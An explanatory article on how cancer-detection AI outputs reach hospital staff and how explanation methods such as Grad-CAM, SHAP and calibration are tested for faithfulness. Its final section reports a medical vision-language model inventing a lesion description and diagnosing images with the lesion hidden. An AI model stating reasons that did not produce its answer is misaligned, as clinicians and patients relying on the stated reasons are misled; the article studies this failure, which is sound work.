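# Explaining AI cancer-detection recommendations to hospital clinicians and administrators

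## What cancer-detection AI tells hospital staff, and who acts on it

Cancer-detection AI is software that analyses a medical image and indicates whether it may show cancer. Hospitals use it on mammograms (X-rays of the breast), chest X-rays, CT scans, photographs of skin and digital scans of tissue slides. Most current tools are neural networks. Developers train them on large collections of past images with known diagnoses, from which they learn statistical patterns that separate images with cancer from images without it. Because nobody writes these patterns down as rules, a radiologist cannot look up the reason for a particular result. A research field called explainable AI aims to supply one.

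The software rarely decides anything alone. It produces an AI flag, meaning any indication that an image may show cancer, and a member of staff must then look again, call the patient back, or overrule the flag. Hospitals, regulators and researchers disagree about how much staff need to know about a flag to handle it well. They disagree partly because they have different staff, outputs and meanings of "explain" in mind, so it helps to follow one case first.

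### One mammogram, from scan to decision

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women for breast screening every three years from age 50 until their 71st birthday. A mammographer, a radiographer trained in breast imaging, takes two X-rays of each breast. Under the NHS's *Breast screening pathway requirements*, two readers must examine every set of images. Most European countries also use double reading, according to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads the images.

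Two readers will sometimes disagree, so programmes need a way to settle it. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) describes the Norwegian method. Each radiologist independently scores the examination from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), and a score of 2 or more from either of them sends it to a consensus meeting, which decides whether to call the woman back for further tests (recall). From 2017 to 2021, Norway recalled 3.3% of women screened and found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations, so roughly four in five recalled women did not have cancer. Another 1.8 per 1,000 had an interval cancer, which doctors diagnose between a normal result and the next screen.

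AI can be used at several points in this process. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on the use of a commercial tool called Transpara as a third reader for 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists first read each examination without seeing the AI's output. The examination went to a consensus conference if either radiologist found it suspicious or if the software gave it the highest score. At the conference, the radiologists could see what the software had marked. With the AI, 2,264 examinations went to the conference, compared with the 1,403 that the two radiologists alone would have sent. After the conference, 838 women were recalled, and 115 of them had breast cancer.

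The software alone found ten of those cancers. It missed 13 others, which the radiologists caught, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Finding the ten extra cancers took 861 extra conference cases and roughly 150 extra recalls. Whether that was worthwhile depends partly on how harmful the ten would have become. Nine were invasive, and all nine were a slower-growing type.

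A woman in England who is recalled after breast screening should be offered an assessment appointment within three weeks of her screen. Under the NHS's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment*, the assessment includes more mammography where necessary, usually ultrasound, a physical examination, and a needle biopsy if something still looks suspicious. One named clinician, the responsible assessor, makes the final decision on the assessment. If there was no biopsy, a second assessor should review the case before sign-off. After a biopsy, a pathologist examines the tissue and a multidisciplinary team meets to agree what to do next.

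An AI flag in this pathway changes who looks again and at what, but nobody diagnoses cancer from it. The same guidance requires image readers to document the suspicious feature and its location clearly enough for the assessment team to find it, so a score alone, even 10 out of 10, would not be enough.

### The forms an output takes

The most familiar output is a mark on the image. Martiniussen and colleagues ran two tools on the same Norwegian mammograms. Lunit INSIGHT MMG, a commercial product, gives each breast a score from 0 to 100% and, once the score reaches 10%, adds a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the suspicious area. The other tool, from the Norwegian Computing Center, places a square on each view and colours it green, yellow, orange or red as the risk rises. Both displays show a radiologist where to look, but not which feature made the area suspicious.

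AI scores are easy to misread. Transpara scores the whole examination from 1 to 10 and each suspicious region from 1 to 100, and a region score of 60 or more gives the examination a 10. A 10 therefore indicates the highest level of suspicion for an examination but a low level for a region. A region score of 64 also doesn't mean a 64% chance of cancer. In the German study, fewer than one in ten examinations with a region score of 60 or above contained cancer.

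Scores can also refer to different events. The product in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* gives two scores, both from 0 to 100. One is the level of confidence that the mammogram shows cancer now, and the other is the chance of a cancer diagnosis within two years. The vendor labels the two-year chance "high" from 1.6% upward, though a patient would probably take "high" to mean a larger chance than that.

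Categories raise the same problem. When an AI tool sorts mammograms into "low", "intermediate" and "elevated", those labels have no agreed likelihood of cancer and no agreed next step. They resemble the standard categories breast radiologists already use, BI-RADS, which have both. The American College of Radiology (ACR) publishes BI-RADS, and its *BI-RADS®* page describes a shared vocabulary with a final assessment and a specific recommendation for each report. *Understanding Your BI-RADS Report*, from the University of Maryland Medical System, gives the likelihood of cancer as 2–10% for category 4A, 10–50% for 4B, 50–95% for 4C and at least 95% for category 5.

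Some tools only change the order in which clinicians read images. Under the US rule for triage software, in FindLaw's text of the federal code, such a device alerts clinicians to urgent images without marking a location or removing any case from the queue. The Food and Drug Administration's device list, *Product Classification*, puts software for detection and diagnosis under a separate heading. That software may show the presence, location and characteristics of a lesion. A US radiologist using triage software may therefore know that it moved a case up the list but not which part of the image was responsible.

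Queue position can also determine how much human attention a case receives. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, a risk score picked out the top tenth of mammograms for faster handling. In the Swedish MASAI trial, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, as Conti (2026) recounts in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

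Pathology differs because someone already had a reason to take the tissue. After the pathologist first reviews a prostate biopsy slide, Paige Prostate gives the coordinates of the single most suspicious spot, according to AccessGUDID's *DEVICE* entry in the US device register. The system in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* goes further, highlighting tumour patterns across the slide and suggesting a grade, a measure of how aggressive the cancer looks.

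Much of the disagreement is over grading. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026), pathologists at two English hospitals locked in a diagnosis for each of 386 patients before seeing the AI's output. Seeing the output and then settling the disagreements led to 21 changes in diagnosis or grade, 19 of them in grade. Local review boards judged that five of the 21 changes could have affected treatment. One pathologist also reported being influenced by the AI before seeing its output. They had noticed a tiny suspicious area, leaned towards calling it benign, and held off ordering a further stain because they expected the software to show whether it was needed. The software marked the area, which turned out to be cancer.

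In dermatology, a patient, nurse or doctor usually picks out the mole before the software receives a photograph of it, so the software has little need to show where the lesion is. It typically gives a suspected diagnosis or a risk category for that one lesion, and it cannot assess a melanoma elsewhere on the body that nobody photographed.

### Who meets the output

The radiologist or pathologist makes the most direct decision, which is whether a flag points to something real and suspicious enough to act on. Other staff see the output too. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied an English programme for chest X-rays and CT scans. Some hospitals planned to show the AI's readout to radiologists only, some to radiologists and radiographers, and some to all clinical staff. Staff were required to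 complete their own assessment before opening the readout. This rule is easier to keep among a few radiologists than in an emergency department, where many more people use the imaging system.

Radiographers have more than one role. A consultant radiographer in England can serve as responsible assessor, making the same judgments as a radiologist. A mammographer may never see the AI score, but sees the woman in person and can record a lump or a change in the nipple that the image does not show. English guidance allows recall for such signs even when the mammogram looks normal, so mammographers need to know that these signs can still justify recall when the AI has flagged nothing.

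The clinical nurse specialist meets every woman at the start of an assessment appointment. Most of these women had no symptoms, and most will turn out not to have cancer. If one of them has heard that a computer was involved and asks why she is there, the nurse can usefully tell her that a person decided on the recall and how often a recall like hers ends in a cancer diagnosis. A coloured overlay from the AI will not help the nurse much in answering her.

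Managers decide which tool to buy, who may see its output, and the score at which it raises a flag, and they must notice if it later goes wrong. English breast screening services already report the rate at which they refer women for assessment, the share of those women who have cancer, and their interval cancers. A new AI tool can shift any of these figures. The *Breast screening best practice guidance on leading a breast screening service* also requires the director of a service to provide assurance that staff report safety incidents.

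### How often a flag is right

Three measures describe a tool's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without cancer whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value, the figure that matters to anyone looking at a flag, is the share of flagged people who have cancer.

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, 60 of them have cancer, and the tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

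| Illustration | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Women without cancer | about 149 | about 9,791 | 9,940 |
| All women | about 197 | about 9,803 | 10,000 |

The tool finds 80% of 60 cancers, which is 48. It wrongly flags 1.5% of the 9,940 women without cancer, which is about 149. The positive predictive value is 48 / (48 + 149), or about 24%. About three in four flags are therefore wrong, even though the tool is right about 98.5% of women without cancer, because they outnumber women with cancer by more than 160 to one. The absence of a flag is more reliable, but about one in 800 unflagged women has cancer.

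The percentages are realistic for a whole screening process. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5% for the AI-supported arm of MASAI. Those figures describe radiologists working with AI, after human readers have dismissed many of the false alarms. Software alone flags far more examinations. In the German study it flagged 1,223, of which 102 contained cancer, a positive predictive value of 8.3%. The counts imply a specificity of about 92.6%. Using that specificity in the illustration, with everything else unchanged, raises the false alarms from 149 to about 735 and lowers the positive predictive value to 6%.

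The consensus conference recalled 424 of the women the software had flagged, and 24% of those had cancer. The software's positive predictive value in this study is therefore 8% if counted before the conference and 24% if counted after it. Staff who hear only one of these figures may badly misjudge how likely a flagged woman is to have cancer.

How often a flag is right depends just as much on the mix of patients. About three quarters of the prostate patients in the 386-case comparison had cancer. If the illustrative tool were used on a similar group, more than 99% of its flags would be right.

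### Three meanings of "explain"

Suppose a woman has had breast surgery, and the software puts her mammogram in its highest category. A radiologist might want to know why the software flagged the image. The explanation could be a heatmap, a clinical description such as "irregular border", or a set of similar past cases.

The radiologist might instead want to know how the system behaves in general. Martiniussen and colleagues reviewed 120 mammograms that two AI tools had both scored in their top 5%, from women who stayed free of cancer through two further screening rounds. The tools had marked only calcifications (small deposits of calcium) in about 70% of these mammograms, compared with 25% of 120 high-scoring mammograms with cancer. Spiculated masses, which have spiky edges, made up 29% of the cancers and none of the false alarms. The study design exaggerates this last difference, because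 the researchers took their cancer-free cases only from examinations that both radiologists had originally called normal, and a radiologist would seldom call a spiculated mass normal.

Staff may also ask for evidence that the tool works on patients like theirs and on their hospital's machines. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, radiologists found cancer in 136 of every 1,000 examinations that the software rated "elevated" in the reference group. Among women with previous breast surgery, the same rating meant roughly a third of that risk, about 49 per 1,000, with a margin of error from 25 to 93. Scores can also vary with the equipment. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the median score from one AI tool was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines, and cancers also scored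 lower on the Philips machines. A hospital that copied its threshold from a site with different scanners could miss cancers without anyone noticing.

A flawless explanation of why the software marked this woman's scar would reveal none of that. Local figures are limited too, because they show how often a tool is right but not whether it is right for a sound reason. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026) cites models for detecting a collapsed lung that had learned to recognise the chest drain doctors use to treat it. Such a model can score well overall and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has not yet been treated.

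### Relying on AI too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Conti gives the example of a radiologist in a busy session who sees no AI marks on a mammogram, signs it off as normal without a close look, and misses a small spiculated mass.

Over-reliance means accepting incorrect AI advice. Automation bias is one cause, but a reader can also study a false alarm carefully and still believe it.

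Under-reliance means rejecting correct AI advice, such as when a consensus meeting dismisses a flag on a real cancer. Under-reliance is hard to detect from how often staff overrule the software. In the illustration, a radiologist who overruled 149 of 197 flags might look stubborn in an audit, but would have made no mistakes if those were the 149 false alarms.

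## How explanations are generated, and technical tests of them

A neural network turns an image into a score through millions of small calculations. A developer could print them all, but the printout would not help a radiologist decide whether a flagged spot needs a biopsy. Explanation methods reduce these calculations to something a person can understand, but this loses information.

An explanation can be good in two ways, which *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* calls plausibility and faithfulness. A plausible explanation, such as a heatmap that covers the lump, matches what a clinician expects, while a faithful one reflects the calculation the model performed. A radiologist can judge plausibility by eye, but judging faithfulness requires an experiment on the model.

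The main kinds of explanation address different questions:

| Explanation | What the clinician sees | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | A coarse coloured overlay | Roughly which areas raised the score? |
| Integrated gradients | A fine-grained overlay | How much did each pixel add to the score? |
| SHAP and LIME | Regions or features with a number each | How much did each region or feature add? |
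| Similar cases and prototypes | Past or typical images | Which known cases does this one resemble, according to the model? |
| Counterfactual image | An altered copy of the patient's image | What change would reverse the answer? |
| Concept bottleneck | Clinical features with a score each | Which recognised signs led to the diagnosis? |
| Confidence score | A number | How likely is the output to be right? |
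| Generated text | A sentence or a paragraph | What reasons can the model state? |

Developers can add most of these explanations to a finished model, but prototypes and concept bottlenecks are part of the model and help produce its answer. Both added and built-in explanations are common in breast imaging. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies. Five added heatmaps or similar overlays to a finished model, six built the explanation into the model, and three ranked the features that a model used.

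### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is one of the most common ways to make a heatmap. It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer produces a set of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps from the last of these layers, in four steps:

1. For each cell of each feature map, calculate the gradient, meaning how fast the cancer score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
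2. Average the gradients over each feature map. This average is the map's weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results together.
4. Replace any negative numbers with zero.

In symbols:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Here y is the cancer score, Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of feature map k, Z is the number of cells in the map, and αₖ is the map's weight.

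Suppose a network has only two feature maps, A and B, with four cells each. These numbers are invented.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Gradients for A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Feature map B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | |
| Gradients for B | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 × A − 0.1 × B | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | |
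| Heatmap | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | |

The top left corner has the highest value. The two cells on the right counted against cancer, but step 4 set them to zero, so a radiologist would not see that evidence on the map. Software also usually rescales the map so that its highest value appears bright red. Even a mammogram with a very low score can therefore have a bright red patch on its map.

The last feature maps are much smaller than the original image because the network shrinks the grid at successive stages. In the mammogram classifiers tested in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026), each Grad-CAM cell covered about 6 mm of breast. A round lesion 3 mm across fills only about a fifth of a 6 mm square cell (7 of 36 mm²), and the heatmap has a single number for the lesion and the normal tissue around it. Software then stretches the grid over the whole mammogram and blends the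 colours between cells. The result looks smooth and detailed, but stretching adds no information about where the lesion's edge lies. A speck of calcium less than 1 mm across could be anywhere in the warm-coloured patch.

Tissue slides raise the same difficulty. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) says Grad-CAM's limits include coarse heatmaps and poor ability to locate several instances of the same finding. The second limit matters when, for example, a slide has three separate patches of tumour.

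Even a sharp heatmap would show only which area of an image influenced the model, not which feature in that area. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a map that highlights the lower left of a mole. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will naturally assume that the model used it. But the model may have used something else in the same area, such as a surgical skin mark, and the map would look identical.

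Radiologists also risk counting the same evidence twice if they take a high score and a hot spot as two separate signs of cancer. In many networks, the score is a weighted sum of the averages of the last feature maps, so the cells of the Grad-CAM map, before step 4, add up to the score apart from a constant. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, conclude that in such networks the map is an exact rearrangement of the score.

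### Integrated gradients, SHAP and attention

Integrated gradients gives a value to every pixel, so it avoids the 6 mm cells. The developer first chooses a baseline image, which is often plain black. The computer then fades from the baseline to the real image in small steps and adds up each pixel's gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, bᵢ is its brightness in the baseline, F is the model's score, and t runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). The pixel contributions add up to the real image's score minus the baseline's score, a property called completeness.

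In a toy model whose score is the product of two pixels, with values 2 and 3 and a baseline of zero, the score is 6 and integrated gradients gives each pixel 3. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient in the final image alone would give each pixel 6, for a total of 12, twice the score. On real mammograms, Jaheen used between 64 and 512 steps per image, aiming for a total within 5% of the correct total.

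The choice of baseline affects each pixel's contribution. A pixel exactly as dark as the baseline always gets a contribution of zero, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero. With a black baseline, the blackest part of a mole may get a contribution of zero, even if its blackness is the reason for a high melanoma score.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payment fairly among players who earned it together. In imaging, the players are regions of the picture. The rule measures how much the score rises when a region becomes visible, and averages that rise over every order in which the regions could appear:

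φᵢ = Σ over S of ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here n is the number of regions, S is any set of regions that leaves out region i, |S| is the number of regions in S, and v(S) is the score when only the regions in S are visible.

Suppose a mammogram shows a mass and a cluster of calcifications. The model's cancer score is 10% with both hidden, 50% with only the mass visible, 30% with only the calcifications visible and 90% with both visible. Revealing the mass adds 40 points if it is revealed first and 60 if second, so its share is the average, 50 points. Revealing the calcifications adds 20 points if they are revealed first and 40 if second, so their share is 30. The two shares add up to 80 points, the full rise from 10% to 90%.

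An image with 50 regions has more than a quadrillion combinations, so software tries only a sample of them. LIME, a related method, hides random sets of regions and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores. Occlusion, which is simpler still, blurs one window of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. All three methods must replace the hidden region with something, such as grey, black or a blur, and the result can depend on what the developer picks.

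Tissue slides are too large for a network to process whole. Software usually cuts a slide into thousands of patches, and the model gives each patch an attention weight, which sets how much that patch counts in the final result. Displaying the weights as a heatmap takes little extra computation, because the model has already calculated them. But the developer trained the weights to help classify slides, and that training does not ensure that they accurately reflect the evidence behind the result.

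### Similar cases and altered images

A similar-case tool turns each image into a list of numbers, taken from inside the model, and shows the stored cases whose numbers are closest to the new patient's. This suits clinicians, who often reason by comparison. But the model may not measure similarity the way clinicians judge it. For example, the tool might match two mammograms because the same type of scanner produced both. The stored cases also need to come from patients like the hospital's own.

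During training, a prototype model learns a set of typical patches, called prototypes, for each diagnosis. It diagnoses a new image by scoring how closely its parts resemble these prototypes, so a radiologist can see that one area resembles a prototype associated with cancer. That resemblance contributed to the score, whereas a heatmap added later may not show what influenced the model's output. The radiologist still has to work out whether the two patches resemble each other in shape, brightness or texture.

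A counterfactual explanation is an altered copy of the patient's image. The software searches for the smallest change that would move the score across the threshold. For a mammogram rated high risk, the altered copy might show a smaller lump with a smoother edge. If the software changes the lump's size, edge and brightness at once, the radiologist can't tell which change affected the score. The altered image also doesn't show a real patient's breast, so nobody can check it against a biopsy result.

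### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck splits the diagnosis into two stages. The first identifies clinical concepts in the image, such as an irregular border. The second predicts the diagnosis from those concepts alone.

Suppose a skin model scores a mole 0.9 for an irregular border, 0.8 for an atypical pigment network and 0.1 for a blue-white veil. The model's second stage multiplies these scores by weights of 2, 1.5 and 2.5, adds the results, and subtracts 2. That gives 1.25, which the standard logistic formula converts to a melanoma probability of 78%. A dermatologist who thinks the pigment network looks normal can set its score to zero, which lowers the probability to 51%, whereas a heatmap doesn't allow this kind of correction.

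However, the dermatologist can see only that the first stage gave the border a score of 0.9, not how it arrived at that score. A concept score can also carry information unrelated to its label, because nothing prevents the first stage from raising the "irregular border" score slightly whenever some unrelated clue suggests melanoma.

Concept models also need experts to label the concepts in thousands of training images. Chanda and colleagues think this is one reason such models are rare. They cite a 2022 review of studies that tried to explain AI on magnified skin images, in which only two of the 29 studies used models that were interpretable by design. They built a system that explains each lesion with the kinds of reasons dermatologists use, and later tested it on dermatologists.

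Developers can also look for concepts in a finished model. A method called TCAV takes example images with and without a feature, such as a spiky edge, and finds the direction inside the model that separates them. It reports the share of images for which moving in that direction would raise the cancer score. That share describes how the model behaves over many images and does not explain one patient's result.

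### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score gives no reason for an output, but it may be the most useful number on the screen if it is calibrated. A score is calibrated if about 80% of the cases scored 80% turn out to have cancer, and likewise for every other value. The Transpara region scores in the German screening study were not calibrated probabilities.

A common measure of miscalibration groups patients by score and compares the average score in each group with the share who have cancer. Suppose a tool gives 100 patients a score of 90%, and 70 of them have cancer. It gives another 400 patients a score of 10%, and 20 of them (5%) have cancer. The gaps are 20 and 5 percentage points. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the 500 patients gives an average error of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

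Developers can often correct a model's overconfidence by dividing its raw output by a constant, called the temperature, before converting it to a probability. For example, a raw output of 2.2 corresponds to a probability of 90%. Dividing it by a temperature of 2 gives 1.1, which corresponds to 75%. The ranking of patients by predicted risk stays the same, so the tool gets no better at telling cancer from normal tissue.

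A model that is calibrated in one place may not be calibrated in another. A score that correctly indicates a 50% chance of cancer in a clinic where 20% of patients have it would indicate only about a 2.4% chance in a screening programme where 0.6% have it, even if cancers and normal tissue looked the same in both places. Thresholds can fail in a similar way. Chapagai and colleagues trained a chest X-ray model at one US hospital and tested it at another. With the threshold unchanged, its sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to under 1%, although it still ranked the patients well.

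Some tools estimate their uncertainty separately. Some run several independently trained models on the same image, and others run a single model many times with random parts switched off. If the answers vary widely, the image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the software can send it for human review.

### Randomising the model's weights

For years, most researchers checked heatmaps by looking at them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a survey of radiology studies published up to January 2021, in which 179 studies offered explanations but only one formally measured their quality. Mammography studies have since done better. Of the 14 studies that Pesapane and colleagues reviewed, five relied on visual judgement alone, seven measured the explanations on their own data, and two tested them on data from elsewhere.

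The simplest formal test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers and generates the heatmap again. This erases what the network learned about cancer, so the new map should look completely different. If it barely changes, the original map mostly reflected edges and textures in the image. In an early study, Adebayo and colleagues found that several popular methods failed this test.

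*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists published results that show integrated gradients and plain gradient maps passing this test, guided backpropagation failing, and the Grad-CAM family giving mixed results depending on the version. Chapagai and colleagues ran the test on their own chest X-ray models, where a correlation of 1 between the old and new maps would mean the pattern hadn't changed. A convolutional network and a transformer, a newer type of network, both passed easily, with correlations of 0.03 and −0.13 after only the final stage was scrambled.

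Passing the test shows only that the map depends on something the model learned. The map could still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Deleting what the map highlights

If a heat map is faithful, removing the areas it ranks highest should quickly reduce the model's confidence. To test this, researchers remove the image piece by piece, starting with those areas, and plot the model's confidence after each removal. The score is the area under that curve, and lower is better.

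Suppose the model's confidence starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as the computer removes successive thirds of the image, starting with the third the map ranks as most important. The area under the curve is 0.45. Removing the thirds in random order might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, with an area of 0.65. The map's smaller area means it did better than chance, so it must have found regions that influenced the model.

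The results of deletion tests depend heavily on what replaces the deleted areas. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven heatmap methods on a breast MRI model. When they removed patches entirely from the model's calculation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random deletion 0.512. When they painted the patches black instead, the scores were almost the same, at 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for random deletion. This is probably because black squares don't resemble anything in a real MRI scan, so the model's confidence collapses whichever patches are painted.

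The choice of replacement also changed which method scored best. Grad-CAM did slightly better than gradient attention rollout when the deleted patches were replaced with white, slightly worse when they were replaced with black, and equally well when they were removed entirely. The model was only moderately accurate (57% across three categories), so the ranking may not hold for a stronger one. But a hospital that receives a deletion score from a vendor should at least ask what replaced the deleted areas.

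Deletion tests have a deeper problem when an image contains more evidence than the model needs. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, studied models that classify tissue slides and searched breast slides for small sets of patches that could each support the model's answer alone. About 73% of the breast slides had at least two such sets with no patch in common. If a test removes one set, the model can still give the same answer using the other, so the removed set looks irrelevant even though the model may well have been using it.

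This may partly explain why they also found that, across nine datasets and nine types of model, removing the patches with the most attention lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) by only 0.033. Redundancy can't fully explain the result, though. Keeping only those patches lowered the score by 0.078, so the attention maps were also leaving out evidence that the models needed.

### Overlap with experts' outlines

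Researchers can also compare a heatmap with a lesion outline drawn by a radiologist. A common score is intersection over union, the area that the two shapes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the outline covers 100 mm², the heatmap's highlighted area covers 400 mm², and they share 80 mm². The score is 80 / (100 + 400 − 80), or 0.19 out of 1. It is low even though the heatmap covers 80% of the lesion, because the heatmap also covers a lot of normal tissue.

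The pointing game is a less strict test, which counts a hit if the hottest point lies on the lesion. Jaheen used it on 1,345 mammogram views with cancer, allowing a margin of 5 mm. Chapagai and colleagues used it on 520 findings in chest X-rays from Stanford, where radiologists had also marked the most representative point of each finding. *PEFT-MedSAM* (2026) reports pointing-game results for 519 skin images.

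| Images | Source of the point | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, earlier benchmark (Pesapane and colleagues) | Three Grad-CAM-type methods | 30–41% |
| Mammograms, non-dense breasts (Jaheen) | Grad-CAM | 58% |
| Mammograms, dense breasts (Jaheen) | Grad-CAM | 44% |
| Chest X-rays (Chapagai and colleagues) | Grad-CAM, convolutional network | 57.5% |
| Chest X-rays (Chapagai and colleagues) | Grad-CAM, transformer | 38.1% |
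| Chest X-rays (Chapagai and colleagues) | Radiologists | 88.8% |
| Skin lesions (*PEFT-MedSAM*) | Grad-CAM | 98.3% |

The strong skin result came from a network that the developers had trained to outline lesions. A good outlining network has to find the lesion, so the hot spot shows little about why a diagnostic tool would call a mole malignant. Lesion size also affects the hit rate. If a mole fills 30% of a photograph, a point placed at random will hit it 30% of the time. In most of the nine misses, the lesion was very small compared with the image.

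The maps had 14 fewer hits per 100 cancers in dense breasts than in non-dense breasts. Lesions are harder to see in dense breasts because the tissue and many of the lesions both appear white. But the dense breasts in Jaheen's sample also had more calcifications (59% of lesions, compared with 32%), and the maps were much worse at concentrating on calcifications than on masses. After adjustment for such differences, the gap shrank to about 8 hits per 100 cancers, which was not statistically significant once Jaheen corrected for the number of tests. Women with dense breasts still get worse maps on average, whatever the cause. The images were scanned films in which a radiologist had already found every lesion, so the test did not include cancers completely hidden by dense tissue.

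Overlap measures plausibility, and a faithful map can still miss the lesion. Jaheen also ran a deletion test, filling in the removed pixels from their neighbours. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the hottest pixels lowered the cancer score more than removing the coolest. So the maps identified pixels that mattered to the classifiers, even though Grad-CAM's hottest point missed more than half of the lesions in dense breasts. It probably missed them partly because the classifiers were using tissue outside the lesion. In a separate test, Jaheen erased the lesions and found that the classifiers had relied on them less in dense breasts.

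An outline may be the wrong standard for tools that predict future cancer, because there may be no lesion to outline three years before a diagnosis. Pesapane and colleagues describe research in which a risk model's heatmaps were concentrated around one spot when diagnosis was up to about a year away, but spread over general features of the breast when it was more than three years away.

### Repeatability and agreement between methods

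A heatmap should not change much when the image changes in ways nobody can see. Researchers can test this repeatability by adding a little noise to an image, making the map again, and measuring the correlation between the two maps. Poolpol and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which deliberately chosen, invisible changes to an image altered its heatmap. A map that always highlighted the centre of the breast would still pass, so this test is only useful alongside others.

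Repeatable maps can also look wrong because they accurately show a flaw in the model. *CAMEO* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing skin conditions in which the ruler that clinicians place beside a lesion dominated the heatmaps until the developers suppressed it. Such a map may accurately reflect a model that has learned to associate rulers with disease. *CAMEO* sensibly uses its corrected maps to prepare better training images, but correcting the maps shown to clinicians would remove a warning about a fault that is still in the model.

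Retraining can change the explanations too. Jaheen retrained the same networks from different random starting points, and the adjusted gap between dense and non-dense breasts in the Grad-CAM maps varied as much between training runs as between network designs. A vendor's software update could therefore change the quality of the heatmaps even if the tool's accuracy stayed the same.

Explanation methods often disagree about the same image. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each method's map concentrated on the chest rather than the arms, labels or background. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.79 on this measure, depending on the hospital. LIME correlated weakly with both (0.06 to 0.45). For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately with each other but hardly at all with Grad-CAM.

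SHAP and Grad-CAM naturally disagree to some extent because they define importance differently. A radiologist with two maps may trust the one that highlights the expected spot. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that this is confirmation bias, and advises staff to check the tool's validation data and raise large discrepancies with the vendor.

Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that they are faithful to the model either. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. They hid each small square of a chest X-ray in turn and measured how much the model's answer shifted. For MedGemma, an open medical model, they compared these shifts with several kinds of heatmap. Attention maps, two variants of them and integrated gradients all correlated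 negatively with the shifts, at between about −0.18 and −0.28, so all four methods tended to give higher scores to squares that mattered less to the answer.

Those correlations are weak, and on a second set of X-rays the correlation for attention maps was slightly positive. The heatmaps are poor guides to the evidence, but these results are too weak to show that they point away from it. The same study found that Grad-CAM maps from two conventional X-ray classifiers matched radiologists' outlines better than chance, so the tests could detect a reasonable map. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) similarly found that existing methods often missed the evidence behind large vision language models' answers.

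### Written explanations

Vision-language models can also generate written explanations. They produce text one piece at a time, each based on the image, the question and the text so far. This process doesn't guarantee that a sentence such as "there is an irregular mass" describes what led to the answer. The model may have reached its answer first and then generated a reason that fits it.

*How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a dermatology case in which MedGemma misdiagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and described a "pearly or waxy" lesion that was not in the picture. The researchers then covered up the lesion in 200 images. The model still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, usually basal cell carcinoma. When the researchers told it to describe the lesion before deciding, it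 declined to diagnose 72% of the covered images, up from 12%, but still diagnosed the other 28%.

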